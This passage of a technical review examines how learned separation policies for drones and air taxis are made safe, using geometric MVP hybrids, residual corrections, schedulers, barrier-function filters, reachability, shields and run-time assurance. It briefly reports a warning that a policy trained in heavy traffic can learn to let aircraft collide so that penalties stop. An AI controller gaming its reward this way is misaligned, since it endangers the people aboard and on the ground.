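The network also had little information about the distant conflicts it was choosing to resolve. At the training density, a drone's four nearest neighbours are typically within about a kilometre. Two drones closing at 20 metres per second cover that distance in 50 seconds, whereas a look-ahead time of 426 seconds at that speed takes in aircraft 8.5 kilometres away. The network could hardly have matched its choice to conflicts with aircraft it had no data on. It may have been enough that neighbouring drones used different times, and drawing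 the times at random from the same range would test this. The altitude version suggests also comparing the network with a fixed rule that turns or changes speed for distant conflicts and climbs or descends only when less than about two minutes remain. Ribeiro and colleagues tested neither random times nor this rule.

### When the settings are nonsense

A nonsensical output cannot make the drone fly an arbitrary manoeuvre, because the settings always stay within their ranges and MVP calculates the command, but it can stop MVP from acting. With a look-ahead time of 0 seconds, no conflicts are detected and the drone flies straight on. The same happens if the network switches off every type of manoeuvre. Allowing only speed changes can be nearly as bad. In the earlier example of two drones nearly head-on, MVP commands a sideways velocity of 1 metre per second. If the drone keeps its heading and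 adopts only the new speed, it accelerates from 10 to 10.05 metres per second, which does nothing to resolve the conflict.

The other drone could still resolve the conflict alone, since either aircraft can do so under MVP. But both drones run the same network and receive similar observations in a symmetrical encounter, so they may well fail together. A designer can remove most of this risk by setting a minimum look-ahead time of, say, 60 seconds and always allowing heading changes. At worst, the drone would then fly plain MVP with a badly chosen look-ahead time. These limits would rule out some of the short look-ahead times that the altitude version used, so the designer would have to check how much of the benefit remained.

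### An earlier version in more crowded airspace

The first attempt at this design did worse in heavy traffic. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020), in *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning*, let a network choose a look-ahead time of up to 300 seconds and one of four combinations of speed, heading and altitude changes. The drone then kept these settings for 60 seconds. The network observed only the number of intruders in front, behind, to the left and to the right, not their speed or distance.

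The study compared three rewards. The first deducted 1 point for each loss of separation, the second 1,000 points for a loss and 1 for a conflict, and the third 100 points for a loss and 1 for each second in conflict. The second and third reduced conflicts steadily during training but left more losses of separation than the first. About 80% of the manoeuvres under these two rewards were altitude changes, which spread the traffic over several levels and created conflicts between those levels.

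The first reward gave the fewest losses of separation, but its policy barely improved during training because about 99% of its decisions brought no penalty to learn from. In its best training run, the policy changed speed and heading with a look-ahead time of almost five minutes about 99% of the time, which is nearly what the fixed baseline did. In the tests, it had fewer losses than the baseline at the low and training densities, and more at the high density. Some of these differences may be chance, since the two systems behaved so similarly and each density had only three test scenarios.

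The later hybrid's success at high density may be due to less crowded traffic as well as better observations. The protected zones had a radius of 400 metres in 2020 and 50 metres in 2022. At the 2020 training density, they would cover about 22% of the airspace if none overlapped. In 2022 they would cover about 0.9% at the training density and 1.4% at the highest density tested. The later hybrid has therefore not been shown to cope with the crowding in which the earlier one failed. The 2020 study recommends training at the highest density expected in service.

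### Turning learned choices into written rules

MVP does well in dense traffic without prioritizing conflicts. Methods that look for one velocity outside all the velocity obstacles have more to gain from prioritizing, because many intruders can block every velocity the aircraft can reach. In *Conflict Prioritization with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuppen trained a network at Delft to decide which nearby aircraft such a method should consider and which it should ignore for the moment. Ignoring an intruder can spare the aircraft a sharp turn, and the intruder may resolve the conflict itself.

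Training used 20 scenarios, each with 11 airliners at one altitude. The network cut total losses of separation over the 20 scenarios from 46 to 12, while conflicts rose from 744 to 789. But it was trained on so few situations that it performed poorly in unfamiliar traffic. In some cases it had only learned that a particular choice, such as giving priority to the most distant aircraft, worked in a particular scenario.

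Cuppen therefore left the network out of the final system and turned its more sensible choices into three rules. The aircraft first selects every intruder it is in conflict with, then adds the nearest others until it has ten. Finally, it drops any that are more than 30 nautical miles away, would pass at more than 15 miles and are more than 125 seconds from their closest point. The rules are more cautious than the network, which sometimes ignored an aircraft in conflict.

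In new six-hour simulations with 30, 50 or 70 airliners, the rules clearly reduced the number of losses of separation with 50 or 70 aircraft but made little difference with 30. Routes also became shorter. Plain MVP still had fewer losses at every density, and its losses were shorter and less severe. It also had the shortest routes.

A system of this kind has no neural network on board, so bad network output cannot affect it in flight. The search for rules used reinforcement learning and led to three that an engineer can read. Part of the gain may come from limiting the method to ten intruders, which a designer could have tried without any learning, but Cuppen did not test that limit by itself.

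### Adding a correction to the output

A network can also act directly on the geometric method's command:

command = geometric command + learned correction

Engineers call the correction a residual. If the untrained network's correction is near zero, training starts from a system that already performs about as well as the geometric method.

The effect of a bad correction depends on how large the correction is allowed to be. Suppose MVP commands 1 metre per second sideways in the example of the two drones, and the network may change this by at most 0.3 metres per second. If the network subtracts the full 0.3 and the other drone does nothing, the predicted passing distance is 41 metres instead of 50. The shortfall is the largest allowed correction times the time left, here 0.3 × 30 = 9 metres.

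MVP then recalculates and makes up most of the difference. If it does so every second and the network subtracts 0.3 each time, the predicted distance rises to 47 metres with ten seconds left and 49.7 metres with one second left. The drone would enter the protected zone by about 30 centimetres, which a slightly larger zone in MVP's formula would prevent. It would also be moving sideways at almost 2 metres per second by the end, because it has to make up the lost distance late. Without a limit on the correction, the network could reverse MVP's command at every update. But a tight limit also restricts the early and unusual manoeuvres for which a designer would want a network.

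*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the idea to the scores from which a system chooses its command. The method starts with a table similar to the one behind ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The table's inputs are the distance and direction to one intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. For every combination of inputs, it stores the expected future reward of six advisories: fly on towards the destination, hold the heading, or turn left or right at 5 or 10 degrees per second. These values are calculated exactly in advance, without a neural network.

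When there are several intruders, the system looks up each one separately and gives every advisory the lowest of its scores. It then picks the advisory with the highest of these. This is cautious, since the most threatening intruder decides each score, but in dense traffic it leads to constant turning. Li and colleagues added a network that takes in the four nearest intruders together, along with the direction and distance to the destination:

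Q = (1 − w) × Q_table + w × δ

Here δ is the network's score for an advisory and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the correction. The network can reverse the table's choice if it scores another advisory high enough above it. For example, if the table scores a left turn 8 points higher than flying on and w is 0.2, the network has to score flying on more than 32 points higher than the turn to reverse the choice. If w is 0.5, more than 8 points are enough.

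They tested the system at different take-off rates in a 10 by 10 kilometre area, with all aircraft at one altitude. They counted an approach within 150 metres as a near mid-air collision. Route length is given relative to the direct distance.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | Near mid-air collisions per 1,000 flight hours, no avoidance | Same, table only | Same, corrected table | Route length, table only | Route length, corrected table |
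|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 | 7.69 | 1.62 |

At a rate of 20, the two systems were about equally safe, given the uncertainty in the figures. At 60, the table alone was worse than no avoidance, because the aircraft flew almost eight times the direct distance and kept meeting new intruders. The corrected system issued fewer advisories and reacted later to distant aircraft, which kept routes short enough to avoid these repeated encounters.

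A simpler remedy, a version of the table that reacted only to the closest intruder, achieved part of the same effect. At the highest rate, it had 29.0 near mid-air collisions per 1,000 flight hours, with routes only 1.30 times the direct distance. The corrected table's collision rate is 40% lower, but a count per flight hour makes systems that keep aircraft in the air longer look safer. Multiplying each collision rate by the route length gives a rough figure per flight, which reduces the corrected table's advantage to about 25%.

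The network also received the destination, which the table lacked, and its reward favoured flying towards it. Some of the shorter routes may come from that rather than from better handling of several intruders at once. Li and colleagues left training a network without the table to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the table made the learned system safer.

Even if the network's scores were nonsense, the aircraft would follow one of the six advisories, so it would never turn faster than 10 degrees per second. But it could turn towards an intruder, because the formula puts no limit on δ. A designer could restrict the network to advisories whose table scores are close to the best score. This would work like an action mask, with the table scores determining which advisories are safe enough.

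A learned correction can also improve one measure while worsening another. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) adds learned corrections to the commands of an autopilot for fixed-wing drones, in a task without other traffic. The better of its two learned versions cut the typical path deviation from 339 to 45 metres but raised the typical airspeed error from 10.5 to 15.2 metres per second. The unmodified autopilot held its airspeed best in all 20 test scenarios. Airspeed errors matter for separation because an aircraft off its planned speed will not be at its expected position.

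### Limiting the traffic before take-off

The policies described so far have to handle whatever traffic they meet. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2023) adds a scheduler that keeps traffic thin enough for the learned policy to handle. The scheduler divides time into 200-second windows and allows only a fixed number of air taxis through each crossing or merging point per window. A flight that would arrive in a full window waits on the ground. An optimisation program chooses the departure times that minimise the total wait. A simpler version handles flights that request departure at short notice, holding each one until there is room at every point on its route.

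Once an air taxi is in the air, the learned policy slows it down, holds its speed or speeds it up. The reward penalises near mid-air collisions, again defined as approaches within 150 metres, and to a lesser extent distances below 500 metres, flying time and speed changes. The same scheduler also limited the traffic during training. With six flights per window, the policy settled after about 30,000 simulated runs, while with eight it was still improving after about 120,000. Without the scheduler, near mid-air collisions remained the largest part of the penalties until the end of training. Chen and colleagues warn that heavy traffic can teach a policy to make all aircraft hold in the air, or even to let them collide because a collision stops further penalties.

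They also changed which aircraft respond to one another. When two aircraft merge, one has to speed up and the other slow down, and it doesn't matter which. If both react, each has to predict what the other will do. In the new design, each aircraft reacts only to those ahead of it, so there is a single best action, and training became more stable. This design gives up the redundancy of MVP, since the aircraft in front will not respond if the one behind fails to.

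Chen and colleagues estimated the mid-air collision rate under high demand with the learned policy, with a simple written rule and with no avoidance in flight, while raising the number of flights per window from 1 to 11. The safety target was 0.94 mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours, a target for small private aircraft in the United States.

| Flights allowed per window | No avoidance in flight | Written rule | Learned policy |
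|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 75.51 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 84.32 | 10.30 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 122.14 | 115.34 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 112.65 | 242.24 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 163.31 | 623.08 | 23.49 |

The learned policy met the target with up to seven flights per window and the written rule with up to four, while aircraft with no avoidance met it only with one. Allowing more flights shortened the queue on the ground. The average ground delay was 158 seconds with the learned policy, 505 seconds with the rule and about 43 minutes with one flight per window. The learned policy added 31 seconds of delay in the air, compared with 15 for the rule, but this was far less than it saved on the ground.

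The learned policy clearly did better than the written rule in this experiment, but the rule is a weak baseline. It slows an aircraft when the one ahead is closer than one threshold and speeds it up when the gap exceeds another, so aircraft swung between their highest and lowest speeds. In heavy traffic it blocked the routes and did worse than no avoidance. A better rule might allow more than four flights per window. The extra traffic under the learned policy also led to more losses of separation (below 500 metres), which the collision estimate does not show. At their respective traffic limits, the policy had 46 losses per flight hour and the rule had 26.

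Meeting the target also depends heavily on ACAS X, which the simulation did not include. Chen and colleagues counted near mid-air collisions, then assumed that about 1 in 200 would end in a collision and that ACAS X would prevent 99.5% of those collisions. Together, these assumptions give one collision for about every 40,000 near mid-air collisions, so the target allows a near mid-air collision every 2.7 flight hours. The simulator probably counts the same close approach again at every time step, in which case separate events would be rarer. If ACAS X prevented only 95% of collisions, the estimate for the learned policy with seven flights per window would rise from 0.66 to 6.6, seven times the target.

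The scheduler makes the policy's task easier by limiting traffic, but it could not separate the aircraft if the policy failed. If the policy always held speed, for example, the estimated rate with seven flights per window would be 122 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, about 130 times the target. Bad speed commands could make the rate even higher. Only the limit of one flight per window keeps aircraft safe without any conflict resolution in the air, and that limit causes the 43-minute delay.

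The two levels can also interfere with each other. The scheduler assumes fixed flying times, but the policy changes them whenever it slows an aircraft down. In a larger network, these timing errors would add up along a route until windows scheduled to capacity received too many aircraft.

### Sending each conflict to the right level

A more elaborate design checks for conflicts continuously and passes each one to a planner according to how much time is left. SkyGrid's *The Case for Modular CDR* (conflict detection and resolution) describes a three-level framework of this kind for air taxis. A strategic planner works minutes to hours ahead, before departure, and can delay or reroute flights. It searches a tree of possible joint plans for all the aircraft, sampling branches rather than trying every one. A tactical planner handles conflicts in flight a few minutes ahead by changing the speed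 or altitude of only the aircraft involved. An escape manoeuvre, based on preset rules and lookup tables, is meant for the last seconds.

The company tested the framework in a simulated network of four landing sites and six corridors around New York. In one case, eight aircraft were due to use a site and a corridor that could each handle three. Two departure delays and one new route cut the capacity violations from 52 to none, while a system that reacted only in flight removed none of them. In another case, the framework kept aircraft on converging routes about 2,000 metres apart, compared with about 1,000 metres for the reactive system and 190 metres without avoidance. In the third case, a corridor closed unexpectedly. The framework rerouted the traffic and left no violations, while the reactive system left 11.

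These three staged situations mostly show the value of planning before take-off. The reactive system also kept the converging aircraft safely apart, so that case can't show whether looking ahead prevents losses of separation.

SkyGrid also ran the same framework once with a learned policy as the tactical planner and once with a written rule. Both were equally safe, and the learned policy gave 16.7% fewer speed or altitude commands. A drop from six commands to five would give that percentage, so the difference may rest on very few decisions. SkyGrid describes the rule as easier to certify, and an operator would have little reason to accept harder certification for a reduction of that size.

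The company argues that replaceable modules allow an authority to certify each one separately. That helps with a module such as the written rule, whose behaviour an engineer can predict. But a module that works correctly on its own can still interfere with the others, so the combination needs its own tests. For example, speed changes in the air can disrupt the schedule made on the ground.

If the learned tactical policy gave a nonsensical command, the monitor would detect the conflict again and send it to the level that matches the time left. With minutes left, that is the same policy. After that, only the escape manoeuvre could save the aircraft, and SkyGrid has not yet built it. In the tests, the tactical planner also handled the last seconds.

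## Checking each command with a safety filter

A safety filter predicts the state that the policy's chosen command would put the aircraft in and checks whether that state is in the safe set, meaning the states that count as acceptable. The filter changes the command only if the predicted state is outside this set. Unlike an action mask, a filter needs only the finished command, so it can check commands from any policy or from a human pilot.

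### Replacing a command or moving it to the nearest safe one

Filters differ in what they do with an unsafe command. Replacement swaps it for a command known to be safe, which may be far from the policy's choice. Projection moves it to the nearest safe command. For the two drones that would pass 20 metres apart with 50-metre protected zones, a 5-degree right turn commanded by the policy would increase the distance to 46 metres. Projection would widen the turn to a little under 6 degrees, just enough for 50 metres. A replacement rule might command 15 degrees, for a distance of 98 metres.

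When the command is a number or a set of numbers, projection means solving a small optimisation problem:

choose the command u that minimises |u − u_policy|², subject to u being safe

If the safety condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. In *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (Low, Aloor and colleagues, 2026), solving it took about 4 milliseconds per air taxi at each step.

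Projection makes the smallest possible change to a command, so it usually leaves the aircraft on the border of the safe set, where a gust or a small measurement error can push it out. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests aiming for a point inside the set, with a learned margin. In the survey's benchmarks, replacement performed better than both projection and masking. That result may not carry over to dense air traffic, where a larger manoeuvre takes up more airspace and can cause secondary conflicts.

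### A barrier condition for two drones

Many filters define the safe set with a barrier function, a formula that gives a number h for each traffic situation. The safe set consists of all situations where h is zero or more. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use one for delivery drones on fixed routes. Every second, each drone slows down by 2.57 metres per second (5 knots), holds its speed or speeds up by the same amount. The required distance is 100 metres, and the barrier function is

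h = |r|² − 100² + 5 (r · v)

where r is the drone's position relative to the other drone and v its relative velocity. The product r · v is negative when the drones are getting closer. It equals half the rate at which the squared distance changes, so five times the product is the change over 2.5 seconds at the present rate. A value of h above zero therefore means, roughly, that the drones will still be more than 100 metres apart 2.5 seconds from now. If they are exactly 100 metres apart and still closing, h is negative.

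The filter accepts a command only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

with γ = 0.2 and "next" meaning one second later. The margin h may thus shrink by at most a fifth per second. If it starts at 10,000, it may fall to 8,000, then 6,400, then 5,120, and so on. It gets ever closer to zero but never goes below it. A larger γ would let the margin shrink faster, so the filter would step in later.

Suppose two drones fly along the same route, one 200 metres behind the other, and the rear drone is closing at c metres per second. Then r · v is −200c, and

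h(now) = 200² − 100² − 5 × 200c = 30,000 − 1,000c

If the closing speed after the command is c′, the gap one second later is 200 − c′ metres, so

h(next) = (200 − c′)² − 100² − 5 (200 − c′) c′

The closing speed c′ is c − 2.57 if the rear drone slows down, c if it holds its speed and c + 2.57 if it speeds up. The filter assumes that the front drone holds its speed.

| Closing speed now | h now | Lowest h allowed next | h next if it speeds up | h next if it holds | h next if it slows down |
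|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20,000 | 16,000 | 13,350 | 16,600 | 19,929 |
| 17 m/s | 13,000 | 10,400 | 4,900 | 7,934 | 11,047 |
| 20 m/s | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,458 | 4,400 | 7,421 |

At 10 metres per second, the rear drone may hold its speed or slow down. At 17, holding speed fails the check, so if the policy commands it, the filter changes the command to slowing down. At 20, no command passes.

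Zongo and Wei's filter then picks the command with the highest h, which here is to slow down. A filter based on projection can instead relax the condition and allow the smallest possible violation. In both cases, the guarantee does not hold for that step. A designer can also have the system switch to a separate controller that does not depend on the failed check.

In this case the lapse does no harm. If the rear drone slows down every second, the check fails once more and then passes, and the gap never falls below about 132 metres. But the formula can also rate a pair as safe when it is not. At a closing speed of 27 metres per second, h is 3,000, so the pair counts as safe, but the gap shrinks to about 71 metres even if the rear drone slows down every second. The formula projects 2.5 seconds ahead at the present rate and ignores how quickly a drone can brake.

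### States from which a violation can still be avoided

Reachability analysis corrects both errors by calculating the safe set from what the aircraft can do. The set contains every state from which some series of commands avoids a violation indefinitely. To find it, a program starts with the states in which the aircraft are already too close. It then works backwards, adding every state from which all possible commands lead into the unsafe states found so far. When no more states can be added, the remaining states form the safe set.

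Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, did this calculation for two air taxis that fly between 60 and 175 knots and turn at no more than about 6 degrees per second. It is harder than for a hovering drone because the air taxis in this model cannot stop. Five numbers describe the pair: two for the relative position, one for the relative heading and one for each speed. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. It is done only once, before flight, and the aircraft then looks up the result.

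For each state, the stored value V is the closest the two aircraft will come if both avoid each other as well as they can from then on. The state is safe if V is at least the required distance. Choi and colleagues subtract the required distance from V to get a barrier function. Because V accounts for the limits on turning and acceleration, a pair in a safe state almost always has a command that passes the filter, except in states where V changes abruptly.

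V depends on what the other aircraft does. Suppose the two drones in the example are 200 metres apart, with the rear one flying at 36 metres per second and the front one at 16. The rear drone slows down every second. If the front drone speeds up, the gap never falls below about 171 metres. If it holds its speed, the smallest gap is 132 metres. If it brakes to 7.5 metres per second, the lowest speed of Zongo and Wei's drones, the gap shrinks to 66 metres and the pair loses separation.

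Choi and colleagues therefore calculate a second value, V_worst, which assumes that the other aircraft makes the most dangerous moves it can. A filter based on V_worst doesn't need the other aircraft to cooperate, but it has to keep aircraft further apart.

Their cooperative filter uses V. Both aircraft solve the same problem to find the pair of commands that satisfies the barrier condition and differs least from what the two policies chose, and each flies its own command from that pair. Each aircraft must therefore know the command that the other's policy has just given, which it would probably have to receive by radio, whereas MVP does not need such messages.

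### The third aircraft

Being able to keep each pair of drones safe doesn't guarantee that a group can be kept safe. Suppose a third drone flies 120 metres behind the rear drone in the example, at the same speed. The middle drone is closing on the one in front at 17 metres per second, so it has to slow down. But slowing down reduces its h with the drone behind from 4,400 to about 2,280, below the lowest allowed value of 3,520. Holding its speed satisfies the condition with the drone behind but violates the one with the drone in front, and no single command satisfies both.

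Here the rearmost drone can still resolve the conflict by slowing down a second later, but in the worst cases no aircraft can. Choi and colleagues give an example with three air taxis in which every pair is inside its own safe set. All three try to avoid each other but still come closer than the required distance. A pair's safe set guarantees that an aircraft can escape one other aircraft, but escaping a second may require a different maneuver. Researchers call these states the leaky corner.

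Calculating the safe set for three aircraft directly would remove the leaky corner, but it takes too much computation. If each of the five numbers describing a pair can take 40 values, the pair has about 100 million possible states. A third aircraft adds four more numbers, which raises the total to about 260 trillion. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) avoids this calculation for three vehicles by keeping the pairwise results and adding an optimisation program that assigns which vehicle avoids which. The method also runs with more vehicles, but its safety guarantee covers only three and holds only if every vehicle follows the assigned rules.

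Choi and colleagues instead describe two conditions under which pairwise results are enough for one aircraft. V must be large enough for the aircraft paired with each of its neighbours, and V_worst may be too small for at most one neighbour. The aircraft can then cooperate with that neighbour, while the others are far enough away to stay clear of the aircraft whatever it does.

A simpler version replaces the second part with a distance. With a required separation of 2,200 feet (670 metres), any air taxi more than 4,600 feet (1.4 kilometres) away can stay clear without help, so the condition allows at most one neighbour within 4,600 feet. This is demanding even in fairly light traffic. With ten air taxis per 100 square kilometres, spread at random, an aircraft would have two or more neighbours inside that range about 13% of the time.

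Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition protects the aircraft it is written for, but does not prevent the neighbours' avoidance manoeuvres from interfering with one another. If two neighbours both turn away from the aircraft, they may turn towards each other. Ruling this out would require checking every combination of interactions, which remains an open problem. Choi and colleagues train the policy to keep a second neighbour out of range instead of enforcing the condition in flight. Their filter then acts only on the most urgent pair.

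### How often pairwise filters fail

Low and colleagues tested pairwise filters without a learned policy, in 100 simulated scenarios where eight air taxis merged into one corridor. Some runs sent each aircraft along its fastest route, and others used a fixed rule that adjusted the aircraft's flight to space their arrivals 10 seconds apart. In the runs listed below as "nearest danger", each aircraft filtered its command only against the neighbour with the lowest barrier value. The joint filter calculated all eight commands together.

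| Guidance | Filter | Runs without a violation | Time until the last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | None | 19 of 100 | 78 s |
| Fastest route | Nearest danger | 90 of 100 | 82 s |
| Fastest route | Joint | 72 of 100 | 81 s |
| Spaced arrivals | None | 43 of 100 | 90 s |
| Spaced arrivals | Nearest danger | 95 of 100 | 98 s |
| Spaced arrivals | Joint | 93 of 100 | 96 s |

The filters prevented most violations but not all, even with spaced arrivals. The best combination, in which aircraft with lower priority did most of the avoiding, succeeded in 96 runs. The joint filter needed the most communication and about nine times the computing time, yet it succeeded in fewer runs than the simpler filter. Low and colleagues explain that the joint filter spreads the avoidance among all the aircraft, which leads to more frequent but milder violations.

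Spacing the arrivals also made every filter work better, because fewer aircraft met near the entrance at once. Choi and colleagues use a learned policy for the same purpose. Before crediting learning with avoiding crowded encounters, a designer should compare it with a spacing rule like this one, which delays the last arrival by about 15 seconds.

A filter can also be left with no allowed command because of how the aircraft divide the work of staying apart. Suppose two aircraft must together add 10 metres of separation, and each filter requires its own aircraft to contribute 5. If one aircraft can manage only 3 because it is also avoiding a third, its filter's calculation has no solution, even though the other aircraft could contribute 7. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, measured how often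 this happens by simulating 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a square 5.2 metres wide, each able to accelerate only in the direction it faces.

With an equal split and vehicles of different strength, at least one calculation had no solution at 51% of the steps, and 118 of 160 runs included a violation. Sah and Keshavan then used an optimisation program to choose the split at every step, to make the smallest margin among the vehicles as large as possible. Steps without a solution fell to 6.2%, and runs with a violation fell to 24, which is still 15% of the total. The method needs a central computer that knows every vehicle's position and speed, although each vehicle works out its own command.

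Their analysis also identifies which pair of vehicles makes the problem unsolvable. In 52 such cases, dropping the condition for that pair made the problem solvable 94% of the time, while dropping it for the closest pair worked only about 5% of the time. So when a filter has to drop a condition, the closest pair's is usually the wrong one to choose, at least for vehicles of this kind. Dropping a condition can make the calculation solvable, but it does nothing to keep that pair apart.

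### Shields computed from a model of the traffic

Reachability analysis treats a violation as either avoidable or not. In real traffic, wind, navigation errors and pilots' decisions make the outcome partly random, and often every command carries some risk. A shield is a filter computed from a model of the environment, and it can account for this randomness because the model can include probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the steps for computing one.

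The designer writes a simplified model with a finite number of states, keeping only what matters for safety. For two drones, each state could cover a range of relative positions, headings and speeds. The model gives the probability of each next state after each command. A program then calculates the risk of every command in every state, meaning the probability of a violation if the aircraft follows that command now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows only commands whose risk is below a threshold the designer sets. If no command qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

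The same risk table can serve as a mask or as a filter. The model can also treat other agents as opponents who always choose the most harmful action. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate this in small grid worlds. A model of several aircraft would have the same problem as reachability analysis, because the number of states grows very quickly with each added aircraft.

The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not that of the whole flight. With a threshold of 5%, a policy could take a 4% risk ten times on one flight, for a total risk of about 34%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, make the same criticism of a related shield, which limits how much each command may raise the risk above the lowest possible level. They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk below a limit for every policy and leave unchanged every policy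 that already respects the limit.

A shield observes one flight at a time, but a policy's probability of losing separation depends on what it would do across all possible flights. The shield therefore cannot always enforce a limit on that probability without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose each flight passes either crossing A or crossing B, with equal probability, and each crossing has a shortcut with a 2% risk of losing separation. The limit is 1% per flight. A policy that uses the shortcut at only one crossing has a total risk of 1%, which is acceptable, but a policy that uses it at both has a risk of 2%. When an aircraft reaches A and the policy commands the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at B. If it allows both shortcuts, policies that use both will exceed the limit. If it forbids one, it will interfere with a policy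 that uses only that shortcut and meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the policy would have taken the worst risks elsewhere. In their experiments, it allowed the same commands as a classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best elsewhere and blocked only a few clearly dangerous commands, but its safety guarantee is weak. They also build shields step by step from recorded decisions, adding permissions as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In the example, such a shield would eventually allow the shortcut at one crossing and forbid it at the other. These shields keep the full guarantee and allow more than the pessimistic one, but they may need a very large record to do so.

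### What a guarantee assumes

A filter's guarantee is a mathematical statement about a model, and it holds for a real aircraft only as far as the model does.

The filter assumes that its position measurements are accurate. In the first row of the drone example, the rear drone is 200 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second, and holding its speed passes the check. If the true gap is 170 metres, the same command should fail, but the filter would let it through without any sign of a problem. A designer can calculate h for the worst positions that the measurement error allows, but the filter then intervenes more often. Zongo and Wei did this in simulations with corrupted satellite navigation, and their filter still barely improved on the unfiltered policy.

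A cooperative filter's guarantee holds only if the other aircraft runs a compatible filter and has enough freedom to carry out its part of the avoidance manoeuvre. A failed radio or a third aircraft in the way breaks that assumption. A worst-case filter does not need cooperation, but it still assumes that the other aircraft cannot turn or accelerate faster than the model allows.

The third assumption is that the aircraft responds to commands as the model predicts. Flight tests with a fighter jet show how much the actual response can differ from the prediction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, reports tests of a filter in the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and the airspace it could enter. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of barrier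 functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Their method avoids calculating the full safe set, which would be too costly with eight numbers describing the aircraft. Instead, the software repeatedly simulates one backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. The smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path serves as the barrier value. If it is positive, the aircraft has at least one way out. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

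command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. The filter therefore takes control from the pilot gradually and returns it when the pilot flies away from the limit. The resulting command is quick to calculate and avoids abrupt changes, but it is not the nearest safe command.

All 14 tests succeeded by the team's criteria. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside the permitted airspace, but it exceeded the g-force limits by a fraction of a g. The software limited the commanded g-force and assumed that the aircraft would approach the commanded value smoothly, but the real aircraft overshot it. A margin on the command or a more detailed model would fix this. A drone filter that projects commands onto the border of the safe set would need a similar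 margin.

Giving the pilot partial control also had a drawback in the tests. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A more abrupt shift of control could reduce the bobbing, but it would leave the pilot with less authority near the limit. The software also began to act quite far from the altitude floor, so it prevented some safe flying.

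These results are the strongest evidence from real flight that a barrier-function filter can keep an aircraft within fixed limits even when the pilot tries to exceed them. They are much weaker evidence that such a filter can keep aircraft separated, because no learned policy flew the aircraft and the tests involved no other traffic. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work. It would require a backup manoeuvre that stays safe while the other aircraft moves and reacts.

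## Handing control to a geometric fallback

A fallback takes full control from the learned policy, usually until the danger has passed, whereas a safety filter only corrects individual commands. For aircraft separation, MVP is a natural choice of fallback because an engineer can check its formula by hand. The hard part is deciding when MVP should take over, since it can resolve a conflict only if enough time remains.

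### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. It has four parts: an untrusted policy that normally flies the aircraft, a trusted controller, a monitor that checks for problems, and a switch that puts one of the two in control. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems, and each use needs its own switching rule.

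The standard for drones is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). One of its examples is a system already in service on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the untrusted component. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, pulls away and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain.

ASTM requires the designer to determine where the monitor can detect trouble and where the fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and to use the system only where both are possible. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the completed recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches. ASTM recommends agreeing on a false alarm rate and protecting against frequent switching. It also warns against using a fallback to make up for a poorly designed policy.

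In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped write the standard, explain the reasoning behind it. The monitor, switch and fallback need the level of assurance that the policy's task requires. If a wrong command could be catastrophic, all three must meet the strictest requirements, but the policy need not. MVP suits the fallback role well because its formula is short. Showing where MVP keeps aircraft safe is harder, because its guarantee covers only two aircraft and the evidence for dense traffic comes from simulation.

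### What triggers the switch

The most direct trigger is the time left before a loss of separation. The monitor calculates this time and hands control to the geometric method when it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 10 seconds, the two drones in the earlier example would be 12.3 seconds from their closest approach at handover, and MVP would command 2.4 metres per second sideways.

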